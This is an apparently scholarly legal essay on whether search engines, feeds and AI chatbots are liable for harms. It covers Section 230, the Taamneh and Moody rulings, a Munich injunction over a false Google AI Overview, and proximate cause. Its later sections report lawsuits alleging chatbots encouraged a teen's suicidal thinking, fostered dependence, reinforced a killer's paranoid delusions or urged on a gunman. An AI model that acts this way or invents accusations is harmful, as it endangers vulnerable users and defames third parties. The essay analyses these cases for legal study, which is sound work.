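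Whether a court treats a failure to act as careless conduct or as a mere failure to help depends largely on how much of the defendant's conduct it considers. A driver who fails to brake is driving carelessly, not merely failing to help a pedestrian, because braking is part of driving. Likewise, an operator that leaves a false medical page at the top of its results may be running its search engine carelessly, although it will say that it only failed to remove someone else's page. American courts have usually resolved this disagreement by asking whose speech the output was, and seldom by studying what the operator did.

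### The *Taamneh* ruling

The main exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. One victim's relatives sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies' platforms and recommendation algorithms had helped ISIS recruit members and raise money. All nine justices ruled for the companies.

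The justices regarded the algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure. The programs matched any content with any user who was likely to view it, and seemed "agnostic as to the nature of the content". Once they were running, the companies at most "stood back and watched". On this view, the relatives were complaining that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, and could identify no separate duty to remove its posts. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court was wary of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance" without strong evidence of assistance and knowledge.

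The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* objects that the Court treated launching a platform as an act that ended once the platform was running. Companies operate, maintain and update their systems, which would eventually stop working if staff did nothing. The post compares algorithms with life-support machines. In *Barber v. Superior Court*, a California appeal court treated each pulse of a respirator as comparable to a dose of medicine that a doctor gives by hand, so switching the machine off counted as withholding treatment. By analogy, an algorithm's selection of each item to display is comparable to an employee's selection. The Court's view also has an awkward consequence: if continuing a service is inaction, then ending it is an act, and a company that cut off protesters in a dictatorship would be actively helping the police.

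This is a good objection to the Court's description. X's program calculates new scores for the posts it gathers, and "stood back and watched" fits the company's employees better than its program. But the objection would probably not have changed the result, as the post concedes, because the companies apparently did not know about the attack and their general services had little connection with it.

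*Taamneh* also leaves much of the patient's case in the drug example undecided. The relatives had to prove that the companies knowingly helped someone else commit a crime, whereas a patient who sues for negligence has to prove only a lack of reasonable care. The Court noted that nobody had accused the companies of giving ISIS special treatment. An operator that promoted the "safe" page by hand, or sold its owner a higher position, would find it harder to argue that it was passive.

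### Section 230 and material contribution

Section 230 ends many American cases before a court reaches the question of misfeasance. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' defamatory posts because it screened out some offensive material. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removes this penalty for moderating by barring anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by another content provider.

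Courts usually ask whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the information came from someone else. The definition of a content provider includes anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, so a user and a platform can both be providers of the same post. Most of the argument is about what a platform has to do to count as a provider.

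In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to the people most likely to respond to them. The federal appeals court in New York held that a company does not become the developer of other people's content by arranging and displaying it, even if users never asked to see it. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part, thought Facebook did more than publish when it suggested friends, groups and events, because it was creating networks of people.

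Courts decide whether a platform has developed content by asking whether it made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. The best-known example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. The website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. Section 230 did not protect these questions, because requiring the answers may itself have broken housing discrimination laws. It did protect the site from claims about what users chose to write in an open comments box.

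The same judges said that a website keeps its protection if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because the deletion makes the message defamatory.

Later courts applied the test to recommendations. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs through a website that had recommended discussion groups to him. The Ninth Circuit described the recommendations as tools for communicating other people's content. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, families of people killed by ISIS sued over videos on YouTube. According to the Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases*, the Ninth Circuit found that the algorithm had amplified the videos without materially contributing to their alleged illegality. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* on the same day as *Taamneh*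 and declined to say whether Section 230 applied.

Despite its name, the "material contribution" test concerns what makes the content unlawful, not what causes the injury. In the drug example, ranking the "safe" page first instead of a warning sends more users to hospital. Under the test, that ranking does not count as a contribution, because the page is equally false wherever it appears.

Most written answers look different under this test. If the system invents a rule that the drugs are safe four hours apart, all the false content comes from the system. A snippet that turns a source's warning into a reassurance by cutting a sentence short is very similar to the deleted "not". A summary that accurately describes both drugs but omits the warning is harder to classify, because everything in it is true and came from the source.

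### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide what its feeds display and in what order. The First Amendment's protection of free speech covers these choices even if algorithms carry them out. The Court did not consider feeds that respond only to how users behave.

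This is hard to reconcile with *Taamneh*. As an article in Lawfare noted, its descriptions of platforms as "passive" and "agnostic" seemed to support the argument that states could regulate them like common carriers, which must serve everyone. The two rulings are consistent if they describe different parts of a system. In X's feed, for instance, the filters that enforce the company's rules resemble the choices in *Moody*, while the scoring program that predicts users' reactions resembles the algorithms in *Taamneh*. A post's position in the feed depends on both.

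If a feed is the company's own expression, the company might lose the protection that Section 230 gives for other people's information. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves, after TikTok's "For You Page" recommended a video of it to her. The judges held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims about them. The mother would still have had to prove fault and causation to establish that TikTok was liable.

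The court also suggested that it might have decided differently if the girl had found the video through TikTok's search function, because TikTok would then look more like a store of other people's videos. The operator in the drug example could use this remark in its defence, because the user typed a question. A patient could reply that the user asked only for information about two drugs, and the program chose which of twelve pages came first.

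New York's Appellate Division rejected *Anderson* in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about a mass shooting. In May 2022 a teenager killed ten people and wounded three at a grocery store in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo. Survivors and victims' families sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and other companies, arguing that their platforms had addicted him and that their algorithms had fed him racist content until he became violent. A trial judge allowed the claims to go forward, but the Appellate Division dismissed them by three votes to two. A further decision in the case followed in November 2026.

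The majority followed *Force* and a 2025 ruling about the murder of nine Black worshippers in Charleston. In that ruling, another federal court compared Facebook's algorithm to newspaper editors choosing what goes on the front page. The majority thought *Anderson* would make platforms liable for every defamatory post an algorithm displayed, which Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. Even if *Anderson* was right, they said, the companies would win, because *Moody* would protect the recommendations as the companies' own speech. The majority openly described this as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose".

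That conclusion is too quick, because people can sue companies for defamation and fraud even though the First Amendment covers what companies write themselves. If a recommendation is a company's own speech, a court would still have to decide which limits on liability apply to it, and those could differ between a political opinion and a false statement about drugs. The majority's use of *Moody* is also doubtful. It held that the exception for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour did not apply, because the companies had allegedly chosen material to keep the shooter engaged. But a program that aims to maximise engagement usually works by responding to behaviour, so a feed designed to keep users engaged may also be one that responds only to their behaviour.

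Justice Nowak, who wrote the dissent, read the complaints as partly about addictive design. The complaints mentioned videos that play automatically, endless feeds, notifications in the middle of the night and weak parental controls, all of which a company could change without reviewing anyone's posts. The dissenters also thought sending different material to each person was unlike editing a newspaper, because some users get puppies, others get white nationalist propaganda, and neither group knows what the other sees. On the First Amendment, they argued that *Moody* concerned laws that forced companies to carry speech, and that the majority's reasoning would rule out claims over missing product warnings, since a required warning is also speech.

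The majority answered the addiction argument by saying that nobody could plausibly claim the shooter would have murdered people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This shows that the racist content was necessary for the harm. But the feed may have been necessary too, because the shooter might have seen less of that content if the apps had let him stop at two in the morning. The same reply applies to Meta's similar objection in the K.G.M. case.

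### The Ninth Circuit's rulings in 2026

In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit reached a result like the New York majority's in *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, although most of the judges who heard the case doubted the law they were applying. The case concerned attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Two Rohingya women claimed that from 2009 Facebook's algorithm promoted posts that drew strong reactions, and so rewarded people for writing hateful ones. The court illustrated their theory with two posts by the same user, a recipe for fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more angry comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more stories like it.

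The judges accepted these allegations as true for the appeal and still dismissed the case. Under the circuit's earlier rulings, matching users with content is part of publishing, even if the users did not ask for it. The judges also found no material contribution, because Facebook gave people empty boxes to write in, did not ask for violent posts, and allegedly treated hatred of the Rohingya like anything else that attracted attention. The judges contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a Snapchat filter displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged young people to drive too fast. Snap had made the filter, and the danger did not depend on anyone else's message.

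Two of the three judges wrote separately to say that the circuit had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon would have followed *Anderson*, reasoning that a recommendation carries its own message, which no user wrote. Judge Ryan Nelson, who also wrote the main opinion, agreed that personalised recommendations could be a platform's own content, but thought the full court should wait for a case about a more modern algorithm. He also doubted that Facebook was a "product", so the claims might have failed even without Section 230. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* called the facts a straightforward case for protection. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed the request.

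In November another panel confirmed that *Moody* had not overturned the circuit's rule on recommendations. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision that does not bind later courts, a woman said that sex traffickers had used Instagram. Section 230 barred her claims that Instagram's algorithms had connected traffickers with vulnerable people, that Meta should have verified users' ages and identities, and that it should have warned them about trafficking. But it did not bar her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without monitoring what users post.

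In the drug example, a duty to put warnings first would require the operator to evaluate other people's pages, so a claim based on it would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit. A claim that a pharmacist had no working way to report the "safe" page might survive. This nearly reverses the ordinary rule about misfeasance and nonfeasance, since the claim about what the operator failed to provide is more likely to survive than the claim about what its system actively did. Lawyers therefore have a reason to describe an operator's conduct as an omission even when they think its actions caused the harm.

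Thousands of people, school districts and states have brought addiction suits against Meta and other companies in federal court in California, and the trial judge allowed part of their claims to proceed. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 protects a company from being put on trial. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not provide immunity from suit, so a company that loses the argument early must normally wait until the end of the case to appeal. The judges noted that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare defendants a trial.

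The ruling did not decide which features Section 230 covers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reported that the ruling let about 2,400 addiction suits continue. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...* because it also makes it harder for small services to end weak cases early. The New York majority in *Patterson* had the same worry. But a longer case also gives plaintiffs a chance to obtain the records they need to prove causation.

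### The Munich injunction against Google

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) went much further in a case about a written answer, brought by a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of the scam, including subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

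A search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations, which now included unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after supposed phone calls. The publishers said the AI had confused them with unrelated companies. On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the summary had changed, and it warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other firm.

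On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not have to find Google at fault to do this. German law allows such orders against anyone who interferes with a person's rights, either directly through their own conduct or indirectly by contributing to someone else's. Both kinds of interference require a causal link, so causation does not distinguish them. For search engines, the distinction depends on whether the company presents the content as its own or only makes other people's content findable.

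The judges gave two main reasons for calling the summary Google's own statement. It did more than list links. It answered "yes", organised the material under its own headings and recommended what to do. It also made claims that none of the linked pages contained. No page connected the publishers with the dubious companies, and the top source did not mention the publishers. The judges attributed the result to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

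Google replied that readers could see from the links that the summary relied on other people's pages, and could check it. The court said that the claim about a connection did not come from those pages. It added that speakers are not excused because listeners could discover the truth by doing more research, a rule German courts already apply to newspapers whose headlines mislead people who read only the front page. The court also said that the summary was complete in itself and did not suggest that it might be unreliable, and that it would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, most searches with a visible summary led to no click on an outside site, which supports the court's picture of readers.

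Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, had been more lenient with older kinds of output. For ordinary search results, it held in 2018 that a search engine must act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because nobody can check the whole web and people need search engines to use it. In 2013 it treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content, but still made Google responsible only once it knew of the problem. The Munich judges thought neither ruling fitted AI summaries, because people can use the web without them and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. They thought applying those rulings would also leave a gap in protection, since the publishers could not sue the linked pages' authors over an accusation those authors had never made.

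This was an interim ruling by a regional court about damage to a company's reputation. A patient seeking compensation for an injury would face further questions about fault and causation. The court also said Google might be required to check a summary only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Google said the overwhelming majority of its summaries were accurate and announced an appeal.

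The judgment applies most easily to the invented four-hour rule. When the summary answers "yes, it is safe" and four pages say so, the judgment's reasoning about wording and structure still applies, but its point about invented claims does not.

### Links, mushrooms and flight charts

In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia held by five votes to two that Google had not published a newspaper article by linking to it in an ordinary search result. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had sued over a result that led to a 2004 article about him. The majority reasoned that the link made the article easier to find, but Google had no part in writing it and did not encourage anyone to read it. Members of the majority left open whether a paid link would be different. The dissenting judges thought Google participated in publishing such pages because its business was to lead people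 to them.

Older American cases show how courts treat dangerous information when neither Section 230 nor a search engine is involved. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had gathered relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The American publisher had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a "product" for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. It also held that a publisher has no general duty to check what its authors write.

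*Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The flight chart, published by Jeppesen, showed the approach from above and from the side. The view from above covered fifteen miles and the side view three, but they appeared to use the same scale. Every figure was correct, yet the Ninth Circuit accepted that the chart was defective because its presentation misled pilots. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the mistake was in the government's landing procedure, which Jeppesen had accurately converted into a chart. The court still upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, because the company had turned the government's text into a product of its own.

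The judges in *Winter* tried to reconcile these results by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. People use a chart as a tool, without weighing an author's views. The judges added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. An AI summary consists of sentences, like the mushroom book, but someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may use the reply much as a pilot uses a chart.

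*Jeppesen* is a useful precedent for patients who complain about presentation, since a snippet or a list can mislead even if every word comes from an accurate page. *Brocklesby* is more striking because it held a company responsible for faithfully passing on someone else's mistake. But pilots paid for Jeppesen's charts and had to rely on them, and the company covered a limited number of procedures that it could have checked. A free search engine covering billions of pages is in a different position, but an operator that sells a drug-checking service to hospitals might be in a similar one.

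### Whether authorship answers the causal question

Courts treat whose words an output contains as a separate question from who caused the harm. A list can put people in hospital even if the operator wrote none of it, and a chatbot's own false claim injures nobody unless someone acts on it. Judges who dismiss a case under Section 230 normally assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true. The Rohingya ruling is therefore not evidence that Facebook's algorithm made no difference to the violence, or that feeds are harmless.

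Who wrote a sentence can affect liability even when its causal role is the same. Suppose a search engine's top link has the title "Yes, drugs A and B are safe together", written by the page's owner, and another system composes the same sentence as its answer. One user reads the title and another reads the answer. Both believe it equally and take the drugs, and neither would have done so after seeing a warning, so both outputs pass the but-for test. Section 230 would probably protect the link in the Ninth Circuit, but the operator of the second system would have to argue that a sentence its own model composed is someone else's information.

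One could defend the legal distinction by saying that it reflects who was able to check. The Munich judges made this point, saying that Google could compare its summaries with the pages behind them. That comparison would catch an invented claim, but it would not help here, because four pages do say that the combination is safe. The mistake was to trust those four pages over the eight that warned against it, and the program that ranked the link made the same mistake.

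Authorship can still be good evidence about causation. If an AI system states a claim that no page makes, the user is unlikely to have found it elsewhere, so the operator cannot argue that the information was already available. In the Munich case, readers who followed the links would have found nothing to connect the publishers with the dubious companies.

The drawback of settling authorship first is that courts may never reach the causal question. They often dismiss cases under Section 230 before the two sides exchange evidence, so the operator does not have to hand over the records that could show whether a ranking changed what a user did.

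## Deciding whether a later human choice breaks the chain

Even if its output made a difference and Section 230 does not protect it, an operator can argue that someone else made the decision that led to the injury. The patient in the drug example chose to swallow the pills, and the gunman in Buffalo chose to shoot. Lawyers call such a later choice or event an intervening act, or a superseding one if it ends liability for the earlier conduct.

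Courts usually deal with this argument under proximate cause. The law needs some limit on liability because causes in fact go back indefinitely. For example, a murderer's grandparents pass the but-for test for the murder.

### Foreseeable harms and the risks behind them

The most famous American case on the limit of liability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man board a moving train, and he dropped a parcel of fireworks, which exploded. Scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train. The New York Court of Appeals ruled for the railway by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless towards the man and his parcel, but had breached no duty to Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing far away. Judge William Andrews, dissenting,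 thought that careless people owe a duty to everyone they injure, and that the law cuts off liability at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, which he called "practical politics".

Cardozo's opinion concerned duty, but courts ask much the same question about proximate cause, often by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited floating cotton waste, which set fire to the oil, and the fire destroyed a wharf. The trial judge found that the company responsible for the ship could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The company could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but the Privy Council in London held that this did not make it liable for the fire.

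Owners of other ships that burned in the same fire brought a separate case with different evidence, and won in 1966. This time the judges concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. They held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk when avoiding it would cost nothing.

A well-known weakness of foreseeability is that it depends on how much detail goes into the description of the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because it described the harm broadly, as a child being burned by a lamp, which anyone could have predicted even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

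The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors that restates US law, offers a more disciplined test in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter would be liable for a gunshot wound but not for the broken toe. A court must ask why the conduct was careless before it considers what happened afterwards, which leaves less room for choosing a convenient description but does not remove the problem, because someone still has to describe the risks.

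In the drug example, putting the "safe" page first is careless because users may take both drugs and become ill, which is what happened. Suppose instead that the reassured user drives to a pharmacy to buy drug B and a lorry hits the car. The list is a but-for cause, since the user would otherwise have stayed at home, but nobody would rank medical pages differently to prevent collisions on the way to the pharmacy. Now suppose that the two drugs together cause drowsiness, and the user falls asleep at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The cyclist never saw the list, but danger to other road users is one of the reasons for warning people about drowsiness, so the cyclist has a much stronger claim than the user hit by the lorry.

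### Free, deliberate and informed acts

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose idea Wright developed into the NESS test, argue in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people tracing a harm back through its causes normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire.

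People do not act freely if somebody threatens them, and young children or people with a severe mental illness may not act freely either. People who are merely careless do not act deliberately in the relevant sense, and people who lack an important fact do not act with full information. If someone gives a nurse a syringe of poison and says it is medicine, the nurse chooses to inject the patient, but the person who lied is the one who poisoned the patient.

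A user who relies on a false answer is in a position like the nurse's. The patient in the drug example takes the pills freely and on purpose, but does not know that they are dangerous together. The operator cannot easily argue that this choice was the real cause of the injury, because the patient made it in reliance on the false answer. The more convincing the answer was, the weaker that argument is.

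Hart and Honoré recognise that people can be responsible for what others freely do. Someone who persuades another person to commit a crime shares responsibility for it. The law also sometimes requires people to guard against other people's wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief took some jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator still had to pay, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

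The Restatement reaches the same result more directly, since theft is one of the risks that make it careless to leave a door open. Hart and Honoré treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain unless there is a special reason to look past it, whereas the Restatement applies its usual risk test to crimes too. An operator would therefore usually prefer Hart and Honoré's approach when a user has attacked someone, but the choice makes little difference when a user has believed a false answer.

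| Who chooses last | What that person knows | Does the choice usually break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| A user who acts on a false answer | Not the danger | No |
| A user who knowingly harms themselves | The danger, though illness, age or pressure may limit their freedom | Traditionally yes, with important exceptions |
| A user who harms someone else | Usually what will happen | Often, unless the defendant encouraged the act or had to guard against it |

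### Users who act on a false answer

Users who know that an AI system sometimes errs still don't know whether a particular answer is wrong. Operators will argue that their users had some information, because Google warns that its summaries can make mistakes and other companies display similar notices. But Xu and colleagues found that cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in Google's summaries, and a user who knew this figure would not know whether "yes, it is safe" was one of those claims.

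A specific warning makes more difference. Suppose the user reads the "safe" page, then a warning from a pharmacist, and finds the first page more convincing. This user is still mistaken, but had a good reason to check. Courts would probably call the decision careless, and an injured person's carelessness normally reduces the compensation without breaking the chain. If the user believes the warning and takes the drugs anyway, the choice is informed and the case belongs in the table's second row.

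Other people can also intervene. If a pharmacist sells the user both drugs without checking, that is unlikely to excuse the operator, because such oversights are foreseeable and a second safeguard's failure does not make the first error harmless. But if the pharmacist explains the danger and the user still insists on buying both, the false page has lost most of its influence.

Doctors at the University of Washington described an example in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning and paranoia. The doctors did not have his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. If the man saw a similar answer, he knew that it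 depended on context but not that he was choosing a poison. He may instead have asked a general chemistry question, in which case the answer could have been accurate. Without the conversation, we can't tell whether he was misled or misread a true answer.

In 2026 a Florida pastor sued over health advice from ChatGPT. If the pastor proves that the advice was false but seemed credible, and that following it caused an injury, the decision to follow it should not break the chain under any of these approaches. The defence would do better to dispute the facts, including what ChatGPT wrote, what cautions came with it and what the pastor's doctors had advised.

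A child who copies a dangerous stunt mostly belongs in this group too. The ten-year-old in *Anderson v. TikTok* chose to attempt the "Blackout Challenge", but a child that young is unlikely to understand that it could kill her. Older broadcast cases were less favourable to parents. In *DeFilippo v. NBC* (1982), a thirteen-year-old died after apparently imitating a hanging stunt on *The Tonight Show*, and Rhode Island's highest court ruled that the First Amendment barred his parents' claim. The court decided the case on the broadcaster's freedom of speech, so the ruling does not imply that the boy made an informed choice.

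### Users who knowingly harm themselves

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding act, because the person who died had intended the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused a mental illness that took away the person's self-control, and where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or prison does.

In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords overturned the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the other man had made a free and informed decision. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in a cell. The judges assumed that he was of sound mind, but held that his decision did not break the chain because the police had a duty to prevent it. They did, however, halve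 the damages.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that the app had made him emotionally dependent on its characters and that he died soon after a final exchange with one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm, and declined to decide at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused his death.

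On Hart and Honoré's approach, the case depends on whether a fourteen-year-old in that state acted freely. If the allegations are true, the app helped produce the condition that limited his freedom, which is close to the traditional exception for illness that the defendant caused. The Restatement's test favours his mother even more. A lonely or suicidal child may rely on such an app, which is one reason to design it carefully, so suicide would be among the risks that made a careless design wrongful.

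The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that it had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that his own misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. The misuse argument is that Raine's own conduct was an intervening act. It is weaker if OpenAI could foresee how teenagers would get around its safeguards, since safeguards meant to protect suicidal users have to account for how those users behave. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, because it bears on whether the company took care and whether the conversation as a whole pushed him towards suicide or away from it.

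Courts have rejected similar claims about music. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a nineteen-year-old killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and a California appeal court ruled that the record company could not have foreseen it. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for the general public, whereas a chatbot composes its reply for one person in response to what that person has just typed. If a user has written about suicide, the chatbot has evidence of danger that a record company would not have.

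### Users who harm other people

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station's owner for a death its listeners caused. In 1970 the Los Angeles station, KHJ, ran a contest in which a disc jockey drove around in a red car, and the first listener to find him at each stop won cash. Two teenagers in separate cars raced after him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. The judges thought it foreseeable that young listeners would race to be first and drive dangerously. They also rejected the argument that the station had merely failed to control other people, since its own contest had created the danger.

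*Weirum* suggests that an operator can be held responsible for a user's conduct when its output prompts that conduct. But the teenagers were reckless and did not intend to kill anyone, so their driving was not the kind of deliberate act that normally breaks the causal chain. The station also encouraged the race directly by rewarding speed, whereas a feed that shows angry posts to an angry man is less directly connected to his violence.

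Courts have mostly refused to blame media companies for deliberate killings. After a fourteen-year-old shot and killed three pupils at a Kentucky school in 1997, parents sued companies that made or distributed video games, films and websites he had used. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because his reaction to the material was too unusual for the companies to have anticipated. The main exception, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), involved a publisher that conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use its manual for contract murderers. A killer had followed the manual, and another federal appeals court let the victims' families proceed with their suit, which later settled.

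The suit over the Florida State University shooting falls between these examples. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, which OpenAI denies. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

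Whether ChatGPT encouraged the man matters a great deal. If it only gave him accurate information after he had decided to kill, his act was free, deliberate and informed, and false information does not explain it. If it urged him on, the case looks more like persuasion, which Hart and Honoré treat as a ground of responsibility even when the other person acts freely. The defence that the information was available elsewhere does not answer an allegation of encouragement, because a public source of facts about guns does not encourage a particular reader.

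A user can also attack someone because of a false belief. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions that she was plotting against him before he killed her and himself in Connecticut. If that is true, his act was deliberate but not informed, and perhaps not free, so on Hart and Honoré's approach it would be less likely to break the causal chain than the Florida gunman's. Under the Restatement's test, the question is whether a careful company would design a chatbot to avoid confirming paranoid beliefs partly because paranoid people sometimes attack those they fear, which seems a reasonable thing to expect.

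### The Buffalo decision

In 2025 the Appellate Division dismissed the lawsuits against companies over the Buffalo supermarket shooting, mainly because of Section 230. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed five issues for the appeal, including whether the plaintiffs had adequately alleged proximate cause and whether judges could accept superseding cause as a defence without a trial. On 23 November 2026 the Court of Appeals also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, but it relied on proximate cause for the main defendants.

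*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes the majority opinion as unsigned, with six paragraphs and fewer than 1,000 words in total. The judges split the defendants into two groups and dismissed the claims against one of them, made up of Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints never specified which features of those services were addictive, so Section 230 still applied. The dissenters agreed with the dismissal of Twitch, Discord and 4chan.

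The majority accepted the factual allegations against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit as true but still found no proximate cause. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the attack was a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed and ran their platforms. The majority called the gunman's conduct "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It decided this point as a matter of law, so no jury will consider it.

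A footnote limits the ruling to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the shooter and he then harmed the plaintiffs. This precedent would not apply to a user who sues over their own injury, as K.G.M. did in Los Angeles, or to the patient in the drug example. A cyclist hit by a drowsy patient would be closer to the facts of the ruling, but it is not very extraordinary for a user who believed a false answer to cause an accident.

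#### Judge Halligan's reasons

Judge Caitlin Halligan voted with the majority but wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products, and she had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with damage to young users' mental health. Four of the seven judges therefore seem open to a New York version of the K.G.M. case. Goldman speculates that the dissent was originally the majority opinion and that Halligan changed sides.

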